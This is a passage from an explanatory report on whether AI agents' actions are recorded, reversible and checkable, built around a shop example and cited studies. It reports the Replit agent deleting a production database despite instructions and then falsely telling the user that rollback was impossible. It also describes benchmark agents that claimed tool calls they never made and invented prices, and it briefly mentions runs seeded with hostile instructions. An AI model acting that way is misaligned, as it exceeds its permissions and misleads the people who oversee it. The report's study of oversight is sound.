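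Researchers disagree about whether an email belongs in this category. *Revisable by Design* classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in R4. The disagreement is mostly about which of the email's effects to count. Even with the same tool and recipient, how much a correction repairs depends on the text of the email. It repairs most of the damage if the agent gave a customer the wrong refund date, but none if the agent included another customer's home address, because the recipient has already seen it.

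An undo button can hide the fact that some effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback window that shows which steps the software would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. A user who pressed "undo" on a failed exchange would then see that the confirmation email would stay in the customer's inbox.

A more capable model doesn't remove these limits. *Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The remedy is to change the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving the irreversible step until last.

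*POLAR* searches for an undo sequence before the agent acts. It scores the whole sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. *POLAR* describes the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery because the software doesn't run it to check that it works.

### Rolling back memory and rolling back the world

Some "rewind" features for agents restore the model's memory but leave most of the outside world unchanged. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, rewinding a session removes everything after the chosen point from the model's memory. The log keeps the removed requests for later inspection, but the feature doesn't manage systems outside the kit. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to memory that lasts across conversations. Its system saves a snapshot of the whole memory each time the agent writes to it,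 and a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier snapshot. It does not undo effects on outside services.

An undo can also restore files without rewinding the conversation. Anthropic gives developers a function that does this for files changed by its coding agent, Claude Code, so the model's history then describes edits that no longer exist. The function doesn't restore files that Claude Code changed only through a *shell command*, an instruction typed directly to the operating system. A user might see most of a project return to normal and not notice that one file is still changed.

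*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this mismatch by restoring the conversation and the working folder to the same moment. It also adds a summary of the abandoned attempt so the agent can learn from its mistakes without repeating them. The system takes the steps before the restore point from its log instead of running them again, so an email sent before that point won't go out twice. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. An email sent after the restore point stays sent, and the agent will know about it only if the summary includes it.

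### Counting calls and counting tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents do something irreversible. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, which businesses use to run their own agents on Claude. Claude classified each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It judged 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

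The estimate has several weaknesses. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude saw only the context of each call, so it might not have known about a backup or a later human review. Some calls came from tests that had no real-world effects. The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering. The sample covers late 2025 and early 2026, and agents may since have started doing work where more actions are irreversible.

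This 0.8 percent is a share of calls, while the 21.5 percent in R4 is a share of registry tools, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents mostly avoid irreversible tools. Suppose the shop's agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If ten of its 1,000 calls in a day send email, irreversible tools make up 20 percent of its tools but 1 percent of its calls, even if the agent never avoids sending email. The two studies also used different judges and definitions, and the registry's 20 servers aren't a sample of what Anthropic's customers use.

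*Revisable by Design* has the same problem. It defines a task's *reversibility ratio*, *ρ*, as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse, and derives that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo. If the shop's other four tools all qualify, *ρ* is 0.8 and the formula predicts at least 200 such actions in 1,000 calls, but the agent took ten. The formula holds only if the agent uses tools whose effects are hard or impossible to undo at least as often, on average, as the others. To know its exposure, a shop has to count calls and look at what each irreversible one could do.

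### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent. According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent said that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's own quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted at the time, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

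Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and the accounts differ slightly. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Lemkin wrote that the rollback itself had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

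The deletion could be reversed only if Replit had kept the earlier data and Lemkin could write it back. The agent's answer didn't affect either condition. But if Lemkin had believed the false answer, he might not have tried the rollback, and the records could have been lost for good even though the rollback worked.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases and improve its rollback systems. According to the version of Replit's recovery guide that covers both kinds of database, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for restoring a production database. With that history, a customer could reverse the same deletion after three days but not after eight.

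An agent can also make the opposite mistake and delete data because it wrongly expects a backup to exist. Asking it beforehand whether the deletion is reversible wouldn't help, since its answer would contain the same error. The shop would learn more by deleting a test database and trying to restore it before giving the agent access to the real one.

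## When can an action's correctness be checked?

A shop has a reason to undo a refund only if someone finds out that the refund was wrong. Checking a refund requires a specification to judge it by, evidence of what happened, a checker who can compare the two, and a cost the shop can accept. The shop has all four if a customer requests a refund for a cracked kettle and sends a photograph of it, but many other actions lack at least one.

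### What a check needs

Suppose the shop asks its agent to make the kettle's product description friendlier. An employee can check that the new text gives the right capacity and price, but there is no written standard for friendliness, so two managers can read the text carefully and disagree. The shop could measure something else, such as average sentence length, but a description could pass that test and still sound cold.

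Sometimes the specification is clear but nobody else can inspect the evidence. *What Info Is Verifiable?* explains that economists treat tomorrow's rain as verifiable and a person's discouragement as unverifiable. An insurer can sell cover against rain because a court can establish whether it rained, but a court can't establish whether someone felt discouraged. For the same reason, a shop can more easily check compliance with "deliver by Friday" than with "leave the customer feeling valued".

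Evidence may also arrive late. If the agent orders 500 kettles for the winter, the shop won't know until spring whether they sold. Even then, if the last one sold in January, the shop can't observe how many it would have sold in February.

The same problem arises when the agent gives an unhappy customer a $10 voucher and the customer comes back, because the customer might have come back anyway. The shop could offer vouchers to a random half of its unhappy customers and compare the two groups. If 80 of 100 customers who got a voucher return, compared with 70 of 100 who didn't, vouchers seem to bring back about ten customers in every hundred. The shop can't tell which ten, so it can check the voucher policy but not the decision to give a voucher to a particular customer.

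Some work also needs a checker with rare expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. These graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' work in detail. But each review took days, and the team could study only two papers.

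Less specialised reviewers are easier to find, but they often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. When competent checkers disagree this often, one person's approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

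The acceptable cost of checking an action depends on what is at stake. An hour of a lawyer's time is too expensive for checking a $60 refund but a small expense for checking a contract to buy 10,000 kettles.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

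Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for most people.

Preparation can reduce the work of checking. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a programmer with good tests can check code without reading every line. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests, which help only with the problems they cover. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates tasks that come with their own tests from tasks that a checker can grade only with privileged information, such as the correct answer.

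*τ-bench* checks an agent's work in a simulated shop by comparing the final database with the correct one for each task. A real shop may choose an agent for its high score on *τ-bench*, but it can't check the agent's daily work the same way because it has no correct final database for each customer's request.

Wei's main claim, which he calls *verifier's law*, is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is because AI can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. This works best if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. A refund under a clear policy meets most of these conditions. The winter order of 500 kettles doesn't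 meet several of them, because the result takes months and depends heavily on the weather and competitors' prices.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence for the law. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. But AI companies have also targeted these fields, so ease of checking may not be the whole explanation. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested the idea more directly. It used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's software tasks on various properties, then compared the grades with how hard AI systems found the tasks. Simple, measurable properties explained the differences in difficulty poorly. This is only moderate evidence against the law, because METR's tasks come with scoring methods, and the test may have included too few tasks that are hard to check.

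If Wei is even partly right, agents will tend to be most capable at the work that is easiest to check. A shop whose agent has handled thousands of simple refunds correctly would then have learned little about how well the agent orders stock, which is harder to check.

### When checking is harder than doing

One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram. Building one takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see that it works. A visitor who sees photographs load still can't tell whether the site also sends users' passwords to a third party.

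Critics therefore reject the idea that checking a result is generally easier than producing it. Their counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Defenders reply that a customer doesn't need to be able to tell whether every program halts. If it's unclear whether a program halts, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, if a customer needs a pile of sand more than six inches tall, checking a pile that is barely over six inches takes precise measurement, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

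Whoever does the work can make it easier to check by attaching evidence. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. Someone given only 8,633 may have to try 24 primes, from 2 to 89, to find one that divides it. With both factors attached, the check takes one multiplication and a quick test that each factor is prime. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can become impractical, but multiplying them remains quick. Similarly, the shop's agent could attach the order line, the relevant policy clause and the customer's photograph to each refund.

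Sending back work that looks doubtful helps, but a dishonest author can make bad work look fine. Critics note that a checker has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Defenders answer that another AI system could do the searching. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

That answer helps with finding flaws, but confirming ten flaws doesn't rule out an eleventh. The two sides also disagree about how often a flaw is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. One defender asked for an example in real software. A critic replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they are rare.

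Checking an action isn't always easier than performing it, but often this doesn't matter. It depends on what the checker has to establish. If the claim is "The refund was $60", the agent can attach evidence for that one number. No single document can prove "The agent did nothing harmful today", because that claim covers everything the agent did.

Designers can limit an agent to actions that are easy to check. Many websites let visitors format posts with a few simple marks instead of HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to check that a piece of HTML is harmless. A shop could likewise give its agent a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an item, and looks up the amount itself. The agent couldn't make up the amount, though it could still refund the wrong item.

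### Checking the result and checking the steps

An *outcome check* tests only the final result, and a *process check* tests the steps that led to it. For the kettle, an outcome check could compare the shop's records with the correct ones and find a $60 refund on the right order. A process check would also test whether the agent asked for the customer's confirmation and told the truth about the returns policy.

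In *Beyond Task Completion* (March 2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas of Amadeus, a travel technology company, measured how much an outcome check misses, using their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, with four attempts at each task, and then applied six further checks to every run.

| Check | What the judge compares | A violation in the kettle case |
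|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | Issuing the refund without the required confirmation |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and the policy itself | Giving the returns period as 14 days when it is 30 |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions and its tool calls | Claiming to have looked up the order without doing so |
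| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent states and the data it received | Inventing a reference number |
| Intent adherence | The agent's behaviour and the customer's wishes | Pressing a replacement on a customer who has declined one |
| Question fulfilment | The customer's questions and the agent's answers | Ignoring a question about postage |

Each check scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a violation. Cao and colleagues multiply these scores by the original result, which is also 1 or 0, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. *Corrupt success* is their term for a run that reaches the right result with at least one violation.

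| Model and tasks | Successes on τ-bench | Successes with no violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra checks also changed the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only outcomes counted, but lower when violations counted too. GPT-5, the best model, completed 58 percent of retail tasks in all four attempts judged by outcome alone, and 24 percent without a violation in any attempt.

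The models broke the rules in different ways. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something after the customer had agreed, then never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 invented prices and flight details and miscalculated refunds. Most of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations involved misstating the policy or breaking it.

The judge was GPT-5, one of the three language models under test. It received the policy, the full transcript and information about the correct outcome. When Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its error reports by hand, they agreed with 134, or 89 percent. They also read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them for each model. Some of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable".

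In these checks, the judge was usually right when it reported a violation. The checks didn't measure how many violations it missed, so the real share of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 may also have judged its own runs more leniently, which makes the comparison between models less certain than each model's own result.

The figure of 27 to 78 percent also doesn't separate serious violations from minor ones. Issuing a forbidden refund and failing to answer a question about postage both turn a success into a failure. Two of the six checks need a written policy, so a judge would have nothing to compare the agent's behaviour with on those checks in a business where experienced staff just know what is appropriate.

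A process check can expose a mistake in the outcome check. In a few runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act. *τ-bench* sometimes counted these runs as successes because the database happened to match the expected state.

### Code that passes its tests

A better outcome check can also reveal problems without examining the agent's steps. Coding agents often submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from open-source projects, grades such changes by running tests on the finished code.

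In research from March 2026, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests covered 95 of the problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code, and they could accept it or request changes, as in their normal work.

The researchers also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, to measure how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50 percent.

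Even after this adjustment, the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to the code's style, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

The maintainers judged the same finished code that the tests checked, but against a wider specification, so the difference isn't between outcome and process. A test written for one bug doesn't show, for example, whether the next programmer will understand the repair. The blogger Keles points out that a machine can check only the facts that a person chose to state, and that two people would probably choose different tests for the same system.

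A failed test was more informative than a passed one. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one problem. For this kind of work, a software team could reasonably use tests to reject code automatically, but someone would still need to read the code that passed.

The comparison was harder on the agents than normal work would be. A human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments, but the agents had one attempt. The maintainers also had to work without the automated checks that projects normally run on new code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems.

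Newer models have replaced all those tested in this research and in *Beyond Task Completion*, so the percentages don't describe today's agents, which may break fewer rules and write cleaner code. But however capable the model, a test verifies only what it checks. If no test covers readability, a passing result doesn't show that a change is readable.

### An edit that lands on the wrong line

Some mistakes are easy to catch before an action takes effect but easy to miss afterwards. Suppose the shop's returns policy is a four-line file.

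1. Returns
2. Items must be unused.
3. Return items within 30 days.
4. We pay the postage.

The agent reads the file and decides to replace line 3 with "Return items within 60 days." Before the edit goes through, a colleague adds the line "Updated in December" under the title. This moves "Items must be unused" to line 3, so the agent's edit replaces that line instead. The software reports that the edit succeeded, but the policy now gives two different deadlines and no longer requires items to be unused.

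*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a *silent failure*, meaning that the action has the wrong effect but produces no error. In a *clean failure*, the software refuses the action or the action doesn't take effect, so the agent can detect the failure and try again. If the agent had told the software to find and replace the words "Return items within 30 days", the edit would have worked even after the colleague's change. If the colleague had rewritten that sentence, the software would have found no match and stopped.

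Althoubi compared ways of specifying where to make an edit, using 640 edits to 224 Python files and working out the correct result of each edit before applying it. When the code had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1 percent of the files without raising an error. Edits that replaced a function by name changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time, even in unchanged files, because some files contained several functions with the same name. Edits that had to match the surrounding text exactly never failed silently.

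The 99.1 percent figure is almost guaranteed by the set-up, because an edit by line number will nearly always land in the wrong place if the lines have moved. The figure doesn't measure how often files change between an agent's reading and its edit. The more useful finding is that the way an agent specifies an edit can determine whether anyone notices that it landed in the wrong place.

Strict matching also makes edits fail more often. After changes to the file, including its spacing, edits that required an exact match succeeded only 17.6 percent of the time. Looser matching, which accepts similar text, succeeded 97.7 percent of the time but changed the wrong place in the other 2.3 percent. When an edit changed several places at once, looser matching failed silently in 39 percent of cases.

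Althoubi then built a method that accepts similar text only if the match is close and clearly better than the next best. The method made one silent error in 8,320 trials. On altered files, it completed only about half of the single-place edits, so an agent using it would often have to try again.

A similar check works for commands an agent gives to an operating system. Althoubi collected 9,930 commands, about four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. Checking a command's grammar and whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Adding a check on each command's options raised the share caught to 95.8 percent, but it also flagged 10 percent of the valid commands, because the programs' help pages didn't always yield a complete list of options. Declining to judge the most ambiguous options reduced the share of valid commands flagged to 7 percent.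 A typical check took less than three milliseconds.

All the errors in these tests were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the tests don't show how many mistakes the checks would catch in daily use. The checks also establish only that an action can take effect as written, so an edit that replaces the right line but gives the wrong deadline still passes.

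### Longer and more open-ended work

Good checks become harder to build as agents take on longer tasks, even when the work has clear answers. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times were guesses.

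Better estimates are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people completing every task for comparison. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work (2 × 50 × 32) and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

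It is less clear how far this progress extends to work without checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point to two research papers by AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave to expert graders. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for running experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

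This is strong evidence about those two papers, but they can't show that the gap is growing because they cover only one point in time. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also come out since. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the experiment, so it isn't independent support for their view.

The experiment also shows that a good check doesn't help if the agent responds badly to it. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly added caveats to their findings and kept the same approach.

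Models check work less reliably when they have no clear standard to apply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's open-ended tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, whereas the GPT-5 judge in *Beyond Task Completion* had a written policy and the correct outcome to work from.

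## Can an action have one property without the others?

An action can have any combination of the three properties, including all or none, so there are eight possible cases. For example, an agent can write a philosophical argument in a shared document that keeps every version. Anyone with access can see what the agent wrote and restore the earlier text, but there is no established correct answer to check the argument against. The action is therefore recorded and reversible but not verifiable.

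| Recorded | Reversible | Verifiable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Changing code on a separate branch, with tests |
| Yes | Yes | No | Writing a strategy memo in a versioned document |
| Yes | No | Yes | Paying the wrong address on a public blockchain |
| Yes | No | No | Giving personal advice in a logged companion chat |
| No | Yes | Yes | Changing a thermostat that keeps no log |
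| No | Yes | No | Arranging a poster to taste in a file without versions |
| No | No | Yes | Quoting a price in an unrecorded phone call |
| No | No | No | Persuading a customer in an unrecorded phone call |

The table lists each property as yes or no, although all three come in degrees. A "yes" means the record is detailed enough, the undo easy and quick enough, or the check practical enough for the people involved. In the last four cases, neither the agent's software nor the system it acts on keeps a log. Someone's memory of a phone call doesn't count as a record, because nobody else can inspect it later. If it did count, almost everything an agent did in front of a person would be recorded.

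### Four actions that leave a record

Suppose the shop's agent corrects the program that calculates postage. It works on a *branch*, a separate line of the project's history that doesn't affect the live website. Git saves the changed lines with a name and a time. Anyone can type any name, so the shop should also give the agent its own account. If the change is wrong, the shop can delete the branch. The courier charges 12 fixed rates, one for each combination of three parcel sizes and four zones, and a test checks the program against all of them. The change has all three properties, but only while it stays on the branch. Once the website uses the new code, a wrong rate can overcharge customers, and restoring the old code doesn't return their money.

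The agent then writes a memo advising the owner to start selling in France next year rather than in Germany. The document's history shows every edit with its time and the agent's account, and the owner can restore the earlier version before anyone acts on the advice. An employee can check the postage costs and tax rates in the memo. But nobody can check whether France is the better choice, because the shop will never see how the same year in Germany would have gone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and concludes that such work needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

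An action can be recorded and verifiable without being reversible. Suppose a shop's AI agent pays a supplier's $400 bill in cryptocurrency but sends the money to an address copied from the wrong invoice. The payment goes onto a *public blockchain*, a ledger that many computers copy and anyone can read. The amount, the time and both addresses stay visible for as long as the ledger exists. The ledger contains addresses instead of names, so the shop needs its own log to show that the agent, not an employee, made the payment. Anyone with the supplier's invoice can find the mistake by comparing the addresses. But no bank or operator can cancel a confirmed payment. Only someone with the key to the receiving address can send the money back, and the shop may not know who that is.

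In the fourth case, an agent in a companion app advises its user to turn down a job in another city and stay near her friends. The company keeps the whole conversation. Deleting it wouldn't undo the advice, because she has already read it, and if she declines the job, the employer may hire someone else. Nobody can establish whether the advice was right. Her friends may disagree about how to weigh money against companionship, and she won't find out what life in the other city would have been like. An auditor could check narrower points, such as whether the agent invented a fact about the city or broke a company rule against medical advice, but the advice could pass those checks and still be bad.

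### Four actions that leave none

A notice in the shop's packing room tells staff to keep the thermostat at 18°C. The agent sets it to 12°C through a connection that keeps no log. An employee who reads the display and the notice can see that the setting is wrong and turn it back. She can't tell when it changed, or whether the agent, a colleague or a power cut changed it, but she doesn't need to know because the notice gives her the earlier value. If the notice gave a range, such as 16°C to 20°C, she could choose a correct setting but couldn't be sure it was the old one. A saved copy of the thermostat's earlier settings would give her the old temperature, but it wouldn't be a record of the agent's action because it would contain no information about the change itself.

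The agent rearranges four photographs on a shop window poster to make it look inviting. The file has no version history, and saving it replaces the old arrangement. The owner still has last month's printed poster, so an employee can drag the pictures back into place in two minutes. But the shop has no standard for judging whether the new arrangement is correct. Tomašev and colleagues treat such subjectivity as a separate characteristic of a task. Their example is designing a compelling logo, for which a person usually has to supply the standard through rounds of feedback.

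Whether the owner's approval is enough to verify the poster depends on what the shop asked for. If the request was for "a poster I like", asking her would settle the matter, and the poster would belong in the same row as the thermostat. There is no such simple test for "an inviting poster".

An action can be verifiable without being recorded or reversible. Suppose a customer phones a shop to ask the price of a kettle, and the shop's AI agent answers $80. He can tell the quote is wrong because he has the shop's website open, and it lists the kettle at $60. He decides not to trust the shop and buys a kettle elsewhere. The shop can't undo that purchase, and because nobody recorded the call, it doesn't know that anything went wrong. The customer's check helps the shop only if he complains. A supervisor listening in with a price list could have checked the quote for the shop, also without leaving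 a record.

Another customer calls to cancel an $8-a-month delivery of descaling tablets, and the agent talks her out of cancelling. She keeps the subscription, so the shop's database doesn't change. She can cancel next month, and the shop could refund the $8, but neither would remove whatever the agent led her to believe. The shop's policy allows agents to persuade customers but not to pressure them. Without a recording, nobody can reconstruct what the agent said. Even a supervisor who heard every word might not be able to tell whether the customer gave in to pressure or changed her mind for a good reason.

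### Six implications that fail

Three properties allow six claims that one property brings another. A single counterexample refutes each claim.

| Claim | Case that refutes it |
|---|---|
| A recorded action is reversible | The blockchain payment |
| A recorded action is verifiable | The strategy memo |
| A reversible action is recorded | The thermostat |
| A reversible action is verifiable | The strategy memo |
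| A verifiable action is recorded | The thermostat |
| A verifiable action is reversible | The blockchain payment |

Three cases are enough for all six claims because each lacks exactly one property and has the other two. The cases also show that no two of the properties together guarantee the third. In the blockchain case, the shop knows where the $400 went and where it should have gone, but it still can't get the money back. The action in the memo case is recorded and reversible but not verifiable, and the action in the thermostat case is reversible and verifiable but not recorded.

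The other rows show that an action which lacks one property can also lack another. The agent's advice in the companion chat can't be verified or reversed, though people may accept advice they can't check because they assume they can take it back. People may also assume that anything serious enough to be irreversible will leave a record, but neither of the two irreversible phone calls does, and the second has none of the three properties.

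Even if the three properties usually occur together, that association is of little use to a shop if the exceptions are the actions it most needs to know about. Suppose the shop's agent takes 100 actions in a day. It makes 70 changes to drafts and internal notes, which have all three properties, sends 25 emails that leave a copy but can't be recalled, and handles five unrecorded phone calls. Of the 95 recorded actions, 70 are reversible, so a shop that treated every recorded action as reversible would be right 74 percent of the time. But it would be wrong about all 25 emails, which are the only recorded actions that reach customers.

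### Checking without a trace

The thermostat and the price quote are the cases most open to challenge, because checking an action requires evidence, and evidence of an action seems like a trace of it. It may therefore seem that any verifiable action must be recorded.

In the thermostat example, the employee checks the result by comparing 12 with 18, which works whether or not she knows how the setting came about. Likewise, anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku grid is correct after the solver has thrown away the working. Counting the result itself as a record would mean that every action with a lasting effect was recorded by definition, including the overnight price change in the shop's catalogue that nobody could trace.

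The price quote leaves no result to inspect, but the customer needs it only until he has checked the website. Similarly, a line judge on a grass tennis court without cameras can tell whether a ball was in or out because she watched it land, even though it usually leaves no mark. A lasting record would let other people repeat the check and correct her mistakes, which is a good reason to install cameras, but she can make the call without one. The customer might write down "quoted $80, should be $60" after hanging up, but the check can't have depended on that record because he made it afterwards.

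The objection holds for some checks. If the specification covers the agent's steps and nobody watched them, a later checker needs a record. Cao and colleagues could identify cases where the agent broke rules but the final database was correct only because they had transcripts of the conversations. They also distinguish lasting stores, such as payment records, from conditions that exist only during a session, such as whether the customer has proved who she is. The next day, the shop's database may still contain a $60 refund, so a checker can verify the amount, but without a log they can't verify whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity first.

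### The same action in a different deployment

An action's place in the table depends on the systems around the agent. If the agent emails the customer about the kettle directly, the shop has a copy and can compare the amount with the order, but it can't unsend the email. If the shop's software instead holds the agent's emails as drafts for an hour, an employee can delete the email during that time, so the action has all three properties.

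The agent makes the same tool call in both deployments, but an action consists of the call and its effects. The immediate effect is now a draft instead of a message in the customer's inbox. When the hour is up, the software sends the email, and the sent email has the same properties as the blockchain payment. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list drafting an email among reversible tasks and sending one to an outsider among irreversible tasks.

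Holding a draft gives the shop time to check it, but an employee still has to read it. If the agent writes 200 emails a day and each takes a minute to read, reading them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. If nobody reads them, they go out an hour later with the same mistakes.

Other changes can add or remove a property in the earlier examples.

| Action | Change to the deployment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
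| Changing the thermostat | The shop installs a model that logs who changed the setting and when | The action gains a record |
| Arranging the poster | The shop turns on version history, with a separate account for the agent | The action gains a record |
| Quoting a price | The shop records its calls | The quote gains a record, and the shop can now check it |
| Quoting a price | The shop takes its prices off the website | The customer can no longer check the quote |
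| Giving advice in the companion app | The company deletes conversations after 30 days | The advice loses its record |
| Changing the postage code | The software publishes each change as soon as the tests pass | The shop can restore the code but not undo its effects on customers |

An action can also lose a property even if nobody changes the agent or its instructions. The person who removed the prices from the website may not have been thinking about phone calls. A shop that had worked out which properties its agent's actions have would need to check again after such a change.

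The shop can log the memo about France, hold it as a draft and save every version, but the memo still isn't verifiable because the shop has no standard to check the recommendation against. To get a verifiable answer, it would have to ask for something else, such as a list of the five countries with the lowest postage, which an employee could check against the courier's prices.

Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among 11 characteristics of a task. They treat monitoring separately, as a choice between continuous, periodic and event-triggered observation. This makes sense, since whoever delegates a task can decide how closely to watch it. But the held email shows that reversibility is partly a choice too. The task in both deployments is to tell the customer about the refund, and the shop decides whether to hold the email for an hour so that it can still be stopped.

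In Waghmare and Sufi's classification of tools, a deployment can lower a file edit to the restorable class if it declares what it will save, how it will restore the file and how long it will keep the copy. The software must confirm the saved copy before the edit and include a reference to it in the audit record. If saving fails, the edit returns to its original class. A saved file can't lower the class of a payment or of a message to an outsider.

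They simulated this rule on their recorded runs, which included 59 additions to files. Fifteen met the conditions, and in the simulation the saved copies restored all 15 files exactly. Only one of the 15 came from an ordinary run, so the rule removed just one of the 1,904 approval requests in ordinary runs. The other 14 came from runs in which the testers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find, though not every addition in those runs was necessarily part of an attack. In this data, dropping the approval step for restorable edits would have saved people almost no work in ordinary runs and would mostly have removed human review from runs under attack. The mix in a real business could be very different.

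### Wilson's four types of agency

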